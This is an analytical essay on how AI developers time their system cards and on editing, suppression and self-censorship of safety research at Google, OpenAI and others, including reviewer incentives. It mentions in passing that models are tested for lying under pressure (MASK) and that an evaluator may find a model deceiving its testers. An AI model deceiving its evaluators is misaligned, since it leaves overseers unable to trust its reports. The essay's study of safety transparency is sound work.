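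If a company's employees start using a model two months before its public launch, a system card published on launch day comes two months after first use. Internal use can be dangerous to outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But it would be odd to call this card late, because a system card mainly helps people decide whether and how to use a product.

Meta's release of Muse Spark falls in between. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* discloses that Meta gave early versions to a small percentage of users before broad availability, after a preliminary assessment and with protections against chemical and biological misuse switched on. These users were members of the public, though the version they used was unfinished.

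The best starting point is probably the first day the public can use the model, even if they have to pay or the company calls it a preview, because the company cannot move this date by changing a label. This is a little harsh on a company that starts with a small trial, so if the trial and the full launch are far apart, it is fairer to give both dates.

Measuring from a later launch date can make the lag between release and documentation negative. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists 14 April as the release date on Google's platform. The card is dated a week before that release, but the listing does not establish when xAI's own customers first had the model.

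### Late and missing cards

The table counts from first public access where that date is known.

| Developer and model | Release | System card | Days between | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Extra testing before wider release |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025, as a preview | Mid-April 2025 | About 21 | Report "forthcoming", with a fuller one due at final release |
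| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | After 17 July and by 20 August 2025 | 9 to 42 | None given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Same day | 0 | No delay to explain |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 2026, day not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 19 February 2026, or 12 February if Deep Think used it | About 19 February 2026 | 0 or about 7 | Earlier evaluations covered Deep Think |
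| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Same day | 0 | No delay to explain |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No card | None for this model |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Dated 28 April 2026 | 20, unless an earlier version existed | None given |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Same day, revised 17 August | 0 | No delay to explain |

OpenAI's *Deep research system card* comes closest to explaining why the card came out after the product. It says OpenAI "took the time before broadening the release" to do more human and automated testing of certain risks. This explains why Plus subscribers got the product later, but not why OpenAI released it to Pro subscribers without a card. OpenAI said it had also tested the model rigorously before the February launch, so it could have published those results then. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from the time,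 complained that there was "not even a public explanation of why there's no public explanation".

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) found in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had still not published a model card a week later. Google then published a six-page card, and appeared to publish a longer report in late June. A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its public commitments. Those commitments set no deadline, so Google had a point that it had not literally broken them, but a promise to publish a report for each major release is much less useful to customers if the report can come months later.

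OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not need a card. A spokesperson said that the model was "not a frontier model" and, according to AllSides (2025), OpenAI did not seem to plan one. OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3, outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Yet it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a safety evaluation. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, readers could not tell whether the increase in capability had taken GPT-4.1 past a risk threshold that GPT-4o had stayed below. OpenAI could have answered this question with a two-page note giving GPT-4.1's results on the safety tests used for GPT-4o.

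xAI offered the least explanation. It presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes, and Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that there was still no card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed, according to the full article as reposted by Today Headline. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" on 20 August, so an earlier version may have appeared in the meantime.

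### Whether the lag has shrunk

The lags in the table are mostly shorter in 2026. OpenAI released the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026) and GPT-5.4 Thinking with the models, and Google did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original card for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August, which 9to5Mac gave as the model's release date.

However, the table includes the four 2025 cases because critics complained about them, and the 2026 cases because they are well-known releases. Comparing the two groups will make the improvement look larger than it is. OpenAI had already published a same-day report for o3 in April 2025, and critics complained that month that Meta's Llama 4 card was thin, not late. A fair comparison would need every major release from both years.

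The table also cannot place Anthropic. Meta's Muse Spark report cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, but gives only the year.

The lag between Meta's launch of Muse Spark and its safety report is uncertain. The model launched on 8 April (Fortune, 2026), and the report is dated 28 April. But Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on launch day, refers to the report as if readers could already consult it. Either Meta published a version on 8 April and later replaced it, or it announced a report that came out 20 days later.

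Meta's later reports give little indication of whether they were published on the day of release. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, both contain the words "we therefore release", but Meta used the same phrase in its report of 28 April, when Muse Spark had been out for almost three weeks.

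The clearest gaps in 2026 involve model variants. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. This is plausible, but the score alone doesn't establish it, because more computing time can also raise a score.

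OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raises the same issue. The blog post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* complained that OpenAI's card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, although Pro was probably stronger at tasks such as biological research. The bloggers later corrected themselves, because Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra computation, and OpenAI had followed the same practice since o3-pro. For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card, saying that the underlying model was the same.

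That argument is reasonable for many risks, but OpenAI itself did not rely on it for biology in GPT-5. It wrote in the GPT-5 card that results from the Thinking version were "strong proxies" for the Pro version, yet it tested Pro separately on biology because the model was near the High threshold. OpenAI could have added a sentence to the GPT-5.4 card saying whether it had done so again.

### Does executive review cause the delay?

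The number of days between a model's launch and the publication of its card does not show whether executive review caused the delay. Suppose two companies each publish a card 21 days after launch. At the first, the evaluators finish their tests before launch and submit a complete draft on day 4, and an executive approves it on day 20. At the second, the tests run until day 15, the draft takes four more days, and an executive approves it the same day it is finished. Executive review takes 16 days at the first company and a few hours at the second.

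To tell them apart, an investigator would need the drafts themselves and the dates on which tests ended, each draft was complete, each reviewer received it and the executive approved it. If the executive asked on day 6 why a number looked wrong and the evaluators took until day 18 to find an error, the review caused the delay but also made the card more accurate. If the drafts from day 4 and day 20 are identical, the delay is much harder to defend. It may also be unclear whose approval to look for, since safety frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority" (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026).

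None of the companies appears to have published such a record for a late card. The available evidence concerns the other explanations.

Unfinished testing explains the Deep Research delay fairly well, because OpenAI said it had continued to test certain risks between the launch to Pro subscribers and the wider release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested the same explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google's card lacked important results. Google's statement of 2 April is evidence against this, though "pre-release testing" may not mean all the testing Google intended to do. Bankston also suggested that Google had a new policy of withholding evaluation results until a model reached all its users. Google's promise of a fuller report with the final version fits this explanation better. If it is right, an executive may well have approved the policy,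 but slow review of a draft need not have caused the delay.

A staff shortage could delay a card even when everyone wants it published, since the people who run the last tests may also have to write the text and answer the lawyers' questions. There is little evidence for this. OpenAI published a card for o3-mini two days before it launched Deep Research, so its staff had just finished one card when they would have needed another. That may be why Deep Research launched without a card, but it is equally plausible that nobody had planned one for the first stage of the launch.

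GPT-4.1 has no card because OpenAI decided it didn't need one, and the company said so openly. The same is probably true of GPT-5.4 Pro. xAI gave no reason in the case of Grok 4, so there is no evidence either way.

Meta's report on Muse Spark has the most detail about review. Meta named its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the key decision-makers on the model's risk level. They consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the process ended in sign-off on the risk determinations. Meta also wrote that it made the final assessment before the model was broadly available. If the sign-off came then too, executives had probably settled the findings by 8 April, and any later delay concerned the document. Without dates for the drafts, it is unclear whether executive review, legal review or production caused any such delay.

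OpenAI's same-day system cards suggest that executive review does not always make documents late. The company told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its "full testing and governance process", and the card was ready at launch. So a company can finish the review before launch if it treats the card as part of the launch. A slow review could still have delayed a particular card, such as the one for Deep Research.

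There is better evidence of executives affecting timing through other decisions. OpenAI's leaders set the launch month for GPT-4o, and the executives who reportedly declined an employee request for more monitoring in 2026 cited the release schedule. Someone at OpenAI also decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card. Even an executive who approves documents quickly could make them late by choosing a launch date that the evaluators cannot meet.

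### A card on launch day or a complete card

A company can always publish on launch day by leaving out whatever isn't ready, but this has drawbacks, as xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows. Five days after the original date, xAI issued a revision that added new results and corrected four that early readers had already seen, including those on self-harm and on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

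The MASK figure could also have affected the decision to release the model. Under the framework xAI published in August 2025, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on that test. If a correction moved a model across such a threshold, the company would have to reconsider the release. xAI listed its changes in a dated changelog, so readers could see which figures to check again. OpenAI gave no such notice when it deleted a sentence from the GPT-4.5 card.

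A model card could also come out on time and still give safety-minded customers little useful information if it is mainly about capabilities. xAI wrote in its card for Grok 4.5 that the document's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities.

Delaying a model card can make it less useful to customers, even if the extra time improves it. If a hospital chooses a model 3 days after launch and the card comes out on day 23, the hospital may already have trained its staff and connected the model to its records. By then, a bad result that would have dissuaded the hospital on day 1 has to be bad enough to justify starting again.

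For most results, the company can publish what is finished at launch and add the rest when it is ready. If eight of ten planned tests are complete at launch, the company can publish those eight, name the two that are missing, and give a date for each. The first customers then know what nobody has checked yet, which they would not learn from a model card that didn't mention the two tests.

This works only if neither missing result could change the decision to release. If one of them is from the test of whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, the launch should wait for it. A company might also put its most awkward tests on the "later" list every time. Readers would therefore need to check whether the promised results appeared and whether they were worse on average than those ready at launch.

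## Editing, censorship and self-censorship of safety research

A safety result that is not published at launch can still appear in a later update. Readers are much less likely to see a result that a reviewer has cut, and they will never hear of a test that an evaluator decided not to propose. The best-documented disputes over editing and censorship concern research papers, which go through much the same legal, policy and communications reviewers as system cards. A company can stop a paper more easily because its promises to report on each major model do not cover papers.

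### Withholding, tone, suppression and self-censorship

Legitimate withholding means leaving something out because publishing it would harm people or reveal information the company may properly keep secret. Editing for tone changes the wording without changing what readers believe happened. Suppression means using power over publication to withhold a true finding mainly because it is unwelcome. In self-censorship, authors leave out or soften something true because of how they expect reviewers to react. An outside evaluator that depends on a company for access to its models can also censor itself.

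Withholding and suppression differ mostly in motive, which outsiders cannot see. One test is whether the reviewer would have cut the same material if it had made the company look good. For example, a model might give a novice a correct procedure for growing a dangerous bacterium in 30 of 100 trials. A reviewer who removes the procedure is withholding it legitimately, and would presumably also remove it from a report on a rival's model. The success rate, however, does not help anyone grow the bacterium. Removing it on grounds of biosecurity is probably suppression, especially if the company published a rate of 2 in 100 in its last system card, though a high rate might help an attacker choose which model to try.

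An embarrassing result can be harmless. Suppose that in 12 of 100 conversations the model introduces itself as a competitor's chatbot. No safety decision depends on this, and a system card cannot include everything, so a reviewer may reasonably cut it. Cutting it while keeping an equally trivial result that makes the model look charming would be suppression, though readers would lose little. The greater damage may come later, because the evaluator who wrote it up may leave embarrassing results out of future drafts.

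The term "self-censorship" fits less well when nobody proposes the study, because there is no finding yet to leave out. An evaluator might wonder whether the model gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English, expect the communications team to object, and propose a different test. Dropping the idea because it seemed unlikely to turn up anything would be an ordinary choice of topic, but the company's records would be the same in both cases.

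### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020 Google began asking its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing dozens of sensitive topics, which it listed on internal web pages. Reuters revealed the policy that December in a story that Insurance Journal carried as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The topics included face analysis, self-driving vehicles, religion, China, the oil industry, bias in Google's own services, and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Eight current and former employees said this consultation came on top of the standard review, which looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Three employees said the policy began in June. Google declined to comment.

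One of the internal pages gave as a reason that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. This argument is stronger for software that guesses people's politics from their faces, which could hurt those people, than for a study of bias in Google's services, which mainly threatens Google. An early talk with a lawyer might prevent an unethical study. Early consultation can also save researchers a year of work on a paper the company will never approve, but it lets public relations staff discourage a study before anyone has a finding to defend.

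Reuters reported that in at least three cases Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The best-known case involved a paper on recommendation systems, the kind of software that chooses videos for YouTube users. Shortly before publication, a senior manager reviewing the paper told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges."

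A draft that Reuters saw included concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version instead says that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The draft had also mentioned YouTube, but the published version contains no references to Google products.

Reuters did not report who wanted the larger changes. Google suppressed some of the authors' concerns if a reviewer demanded the changes, but the authors censored themselves if they made them unprompted after the message about tone, since they went further than the manager had asked. The published paper was the same either way, and the manager's qualification could protect readers only if the authors believed it.

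The other two cases are milder. According to an unnamed source, company reviewers asked for a paper on understanding foreign languages to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The published version states in one sentence that the researchers used Google Translate and in another that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations, so a careful reader can still infer that Google Translate made mistakes.

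In the third paper, researchers found that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A draft described how this could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed the legal risks after the review. Google had a decent case for the removal, because computer scientists have no special authority on European law and a plaintiff could quote their opinion against the company in court. The paper kept the technical finding, which any outside lawyer could use.

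Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, was much more critical of the lawyers. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reported that Carlini sent a long internal email about their changes to a paper on language models, probably the same one, and likened the changes to "Big Brother stepping in". He complained that they downplayed the problems and removed references to Google's own technology. If he was right, the lawyers removed more than amateur legal opinion, and their changes also gave readers less reason to ask whether Google's models leaked data.

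Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three altered papers Reuters reported are therefore poor evidence that Google routinely rewrote such work, though Reuters could count only the cases it heard about. Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's harms.

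### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, and both had worked on the original proposal for model cards. In late 2020 Gebru and Google fell out over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper she and Mitchell had written with colleagues and with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper surveys existing research on large language models, without new experiments, and describes four risks, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises: the models cost a lot of money and use a lot of energy, they learn prejudice from more text than anyone can check, they draw researchers away from other approaches, and people can use them to deceive.

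Dean gave Google's account in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published alongside one of Gebru's. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said a team from several departments then found that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". In his account, it discussed the models' environmental impact but not newer work on efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without covering recent attempts to reduce it. According to Dean, Gebru threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone he and Megan Kacholia, a vice president, had consulted. Google accepted what it called her resignation.

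Gebru wrote in her own email that she had told the policy and public relations staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months she heard nothing from policy and public relations except requests for updates. Then Kacholia called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. According to Simonite, Gebru could instead remove her name and those of several team members. Her manager could read her the objections, but could not give her the document or tell her who had written it.

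Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she sent a six-page reply asking what she should change, and that Kacholia then asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was ready. Kacholia wrote back, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." Gebru says Google fired her, and Google maintained that she had resigned.

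The two accounts of the timing can both be true. Many people at Google knew about the project, including Dean, who had told Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it", but the official reviewers may have received the finished text very late. Google had reason to complain about a missed deadline, but Dean conceded in his email that someone had approved the paper for submission.

Jeff Dean's complaint that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ignored relevant research is hard to accept as the main reason for Google's objection. The paper had 128 references, and the conference's own reviewers accepted it. According to MIT Technology Review, which obtained a copy, "Stochastic Parrots" mentioned work on smaller models and on measuring bias but argued that it was not enough. Emily Bender, a co-author, was willing to add more citations, which usually takes no more than an afternoon.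 Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the confidential document also contained the objection that Google had "engineered" all its uses of these models to avoid the problems in the paper. If this was true, the paper should have included it. Google could have shown the authors its evidence or published a reply. It did neither when it had a manager read the claim aloud, so the authors could not check it.

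Google's order looks more like suppression than editing, because the company did not offer to approve a revised version of the paper. Simonite could not establish who decided to block it or why. One employee said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with teams that worked on similar subjects. Google said managers had been guarded because they feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

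Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said the company had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Dean apologised for handling Gebru's departure without enough sensitivity, and promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's priorities. A Google source told Simonite this meant future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

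Some of Gebru's colleagues feared that Google would police their work more closely. Gebru and Google gave different accounts of her departure, but in both, a prominent critic lost her job within days of challenging a reviewer's decision. Either account could influence which projects other researchers chose. Her paper still reached the public, but her colleagues may then have decided not to write others.

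### Publication limits at OpenAI

In December 2025 Wired reported similar complaints at OpenAI. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter said the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, they said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. Wired's sources said he wrote in a parting message of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI. Cunningham declined to comment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported the message more strongly, as if he had written that the team was already little more than an advocacy arm.

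Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes" and should also "build the solutions". A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025).

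Kwon's principle is sensible for a company's products but risky as a rule for publishing. Under it, economists who found that AI was eliminating junior jobs might have to wait for colleagues to design a retraining programme before publishing. But Kwon did not say that findings should wait, and no published account identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked. Friedlander's reply did not settle the matter either, because reviewers can become stricter even as a team grows.

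OpenAI does publish research on how AI affects jobs. *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs among the things its team measures, and *The AI jobs transition framework* says the company wanted to avoid both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. According to Morningstar, an OpenAI economist put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term, but the study found that even those jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost. Because these findings are fairly reassuring, their publication is weak evidence that OpenAI would publish bleak ones.

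Wired's report concerns economic research and only partly applies to safety research. OpenAI has promised to publish safety information about its major deployments, so outsiders can notice a missing system card, but no one expects a particular paper on jobs. The economists also work closer to the company's lobbying. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Safety evaluators send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, which needs to see unfavorable results to do its job. Still, both kinds of research can embarrass OpenAI, and evaluators can see what happened to the economists. The report makes it somewhat more plausible that OpenAI would hold back an awkward safety result, but it is not evidence that the company has done so.

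Miles Brundage, whose teams drove OpenAI's first several system cards, was its senior adviser on readiness for very advanced AI when he left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's outputs from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of them, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

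Brundage's account is credible because he had little obvious grievance. He called OpenAI an exciting place to work, encouraged most people to consider joining it, and gave other reasons for leaving, which he declined to rank. But he did not claim that anyone had removed a safety finding. He was mostly concerned with policy research, which he thought benefited more than safety work from being done outside the industry.

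Fortune (2024) linked his complaint to an earlier quarrel, in which Sam Altman berated Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner's role was to oversee OpenAI and she did not need its approval to publish, so the quarrel is not evidence about its publication rules. An employee who heard about it might still have hesitated to criticise OpenAI in a draft.

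### Why people keep bad news to themselves

People may hold back bad news even when nobody has threatened them. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Students who had come for an experiment learned that another participant should phone home about either very good or very bad news. When he arrived, the students were more likely to tell him the news was good than to tell him it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from keeping mum about undesirable messages.

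The students had not caused the bad news and had no career at stake, so discomfort alone may be enough to keep people quiet. An evaluator who has to tell an executive that a launch should wait probably feels at least as uncomfortable. But the students were also dealing with a stranger's private affairs, and some may have thought that his family should tell him. An evaluator's job is to find bad news, and the results are kept in shared records, so evaluators seem more likely to soften a result or place it deep in a long document than to leave it unreported.

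In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of why whole organisations stay quiet about problems that many employees can see. In their theory, managers who fear negative feedback, and who believe that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy, centralise decisions and react badly to dissent. Employees talk to one another about what they have seen and come to share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Morrison and Milliken based the theory on earlier research and did not test it on data of their own.

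The theory fits parts of Gebru's account, especially the anonymous objections and the colleagues who looked on. It fits OpenAI less well, because employees there emailed top executives about weak monitoring and many others talked to journalists. The theory is also broad enough to explain almost any unhappy workplace after the fact. Its most useful implication for safety research is that evaluators may hold back even if no reviewer has ever cut their work, because they have heard what happened to someone else's.

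### Detecting self-censorship

An investigator looking for interference would naturally begin with the log of changes that reviewers made to drafts. But a log with few changes is compatible with both a candid process and one whose authors have learned what reviewers will cut. Let r be the number of unwelcome results that the evaluators have, d the number they put in their drafts, and p the number that the company publishes. The total loss to readers is

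r − p = (r − d) + (d − p)

The log contains only the second part, d − p. Suppose a team has 20 unwelcome results every year. In the first year it drafts all 20 and reviewers cut 12, so readers see eight. By the third year the team drafts only nine and reviewers cut one, so readers still see eight, although the number of cuts has fallen from 12 to one. If the reviewers had become more tolerant instead, the team might have drafted all 20 and lost one. Readers would have seen 19, and the log would still have contained a single cut.

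An investigator needs the raw results and the authors' first draft to find what was left out. Not every omission is self-censorship, because authors also leave out results that are trivial or unreliable. The investigator could draw a random sample of results of similar quality and check how many reached the draft. If the authors had included 80% of the favourable results and 40% of the unfavourable ones, they would need to explain the difference. This is probably the best method available because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting anything, though it cannot detect studies that nobody ran.

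Evaluators could disclose such studies in a confidential survey, if they trusted it. The company would ask whether, in the past year, they had dropped a result or a proposal because of how reviewers might react. In a small team, even an anonymous answer can give its author away. A standard technique called randomised response offers some protection. Each person tosses a coin in private, ticks "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails, so a "yes" does not expose anyone. If y is the share of people who tick "yes", the estimated share who have censored themselves is

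2y − 1

If 26 of 40 evaluators tick "yes", y is 65% and the estimate is 30%. The 95% interval runs from about 0% to 60%, so the company would learn very little. An outside body could instead collect ordinary answers, keep them confidential and publish only the totals, perhaps for several companies at once.

Former employees have less to fear from a reviewer, but until May 2024 OpenAI gave many of them a strong reason to keep quiet. Departing staff who did not sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Vox reported that the agreement lasted for life and that people who signed could not even acknowledge it existed (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid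 losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he had given up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement (Fortune, 2024).

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. According to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024), documents that Vox then obtained showed the company pressing departing employees to sign. NBC Los Angeles reported that on 23 May OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their equity or enforce the agreements. It made an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of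 past employees and that Kwon had apologised for the distress.

OpenAI's agreements with departing employees barred criticism of every kind, but there is no public evidence that the company used one to hide an evaluation. Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left before OpenAI changed the terms in May 2024 is almost no evidence that its reviewers were fair. Brundage announced his departure five months after the change and could describe the publication limits openly.

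Exit accounts also come disproportionately from people who left unhappy. An outside body could reduce this bias by asking every departing evaluator the same questions, ideally with legal protection for those who answer. The questions should ask for specifics, such as the name of a test and the month in which its results disappeared from the draft, so that an investigator knows which raw records to open. General claims such as "the culture discouraged criticism" are hard to check.

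## What reviewers stand to gain and lose

OpenAI's old exit agreements gave departing employees a financial reason not to speak freely. Employees who stay and review safety documents also have something to gain or lose from what the documents contain, but outsiders know little about these incentives. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from zero to two on how much each disclosed about the selection and pay of its evaluators. Seventeen scored zero and three scored one. The average of 0.15 was the lowest of the nine items they examined.

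The table describes how companies ordinarily arrange these jobs. A particular developer may do things differently.

| Reviewer | Who usually sets pay and promotion | If a damaging finding appears | If someone leaves it out | If the omission comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Head of the safety team | Credit for good work, perhaps blame for a delay | Months of work disappear | Vindication, unless the evaluator agreed to the cut |
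| Safety lead | Chief executive or head of research | Worse relations with product teams | An easier launch and a frustrated team | Serious damage to a professional reputation |
| Lawyer | General counsel | Plaintiffs can quote it | The company may have misled its customers | Possible professional discipline |
| Communications staff | Head of communications or policy | Bad headlines the same day | A quiet launch | Worse headlines, perhaps after they have changed jobs |
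| Product head | Chief executive | Lost sales or a postponed launch | A launch on schedule | Often little, since others handled the text |
| Chief executive | Board | Awkward questions from customers and investors | Sales begin and few outsiders ask about the risk | Public blame, possibly dismissal |
| Board member | Whoever elects the board | Questions about oversight | Often nothing, because the member never hears of it | Embarrassment, occasionally a lawsuit |

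An evaluator and a communications officer can have opposite interests in the same sentence of a model's documentation. The evaluator may have spent two months establishing that the model deceives its testers, and researchers at other companies will respect that result. The communications officer will have to answer questions about it on launch day.

The safety lead's position is more awkward, because the lead needs executives' goodwill to get staff and computing power for the next round of tests. A lead might think it sensible to give up one finding to protect ten future ones. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group face a similar problem, because the leadership they advise appoints them for renewable one-year terms. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has dropped a member for unwelcome advice.

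Lawyers have reasons both to cut a finding and to keep it, since plaintiffs can quote a published finding but can also sue over an omission. In 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users, as Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*. A lawyer with that verdict in mind may support the evaluator more strongly than any other reviewer does.

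AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, which gives most of the people in the table a financial interest in a smooth launch. For senior people, that interest can be very large. When Anthropic prepared to go public in the autumn of 2026, each of its seven co-founders held between 241 and 246 million shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put the company's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. A finding that reduced this by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion in total.

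Owning shares can also make someone careful, because a concealed danger that later caused a disaster might destroy the company. This effect depends largely on when the owner can sell. An employee who plans to sell next year gains from a launch without controversy and may have sold every share before the omission is discovered, whereas a founder who plans to hold for decades would bear the loss.

Anthropic separates some of its oversight from ownership through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trustees have no financial stake, so they would lose no money if Anthropic published a damaging finding or if someone exposed an omission. The arrangement therefore relies on their sense of duty and concern for their reputations, and it works only if they learn of the finding.

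The separation is incomplete. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his analysis of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. KSL reports that Anthropic is also using an exemption for majority-controlled companies to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee. An executive therefore has a say in who joins the board that oversees her. The board's safety and risk committee had two members, both from outside the founding group: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

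### When leaving something out pays

A simple rule captures most of these pressures. Let C be the personal cost to a reviewer of publishing a damaging finding. Let F be the personal penalty if others discover that the reviewer left it out, and p the chance that they discover the omission and trace it to the reviewer. The reviewer gains by omitting the finding when

C > p × F

As an invented example, suppose C is 10, representing a smaller bonus and a month of bad relations with the product team, and F is 100, representing the loss of a job and a reputation. The threshold for p is then C/F, or 0.1. A reviewer who puts the chance of discovery at 5% expects a penalty of 5, which is less than C, and gains by leaving the finding out. At 20%, the expected penalty is 20, and the reviewer does better by publishing it.

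A company can lower C by separating bonuses from launch dates. If C falls to 4, the threshold falls to 0.04, and the same 5% chance of discovery deters the omission. C may even be negative for an evaluator whose company promotes people for finding serious problems. A race with a competitor, such as Google's with OpenAI before the launch of Bard, raises C for everyone.

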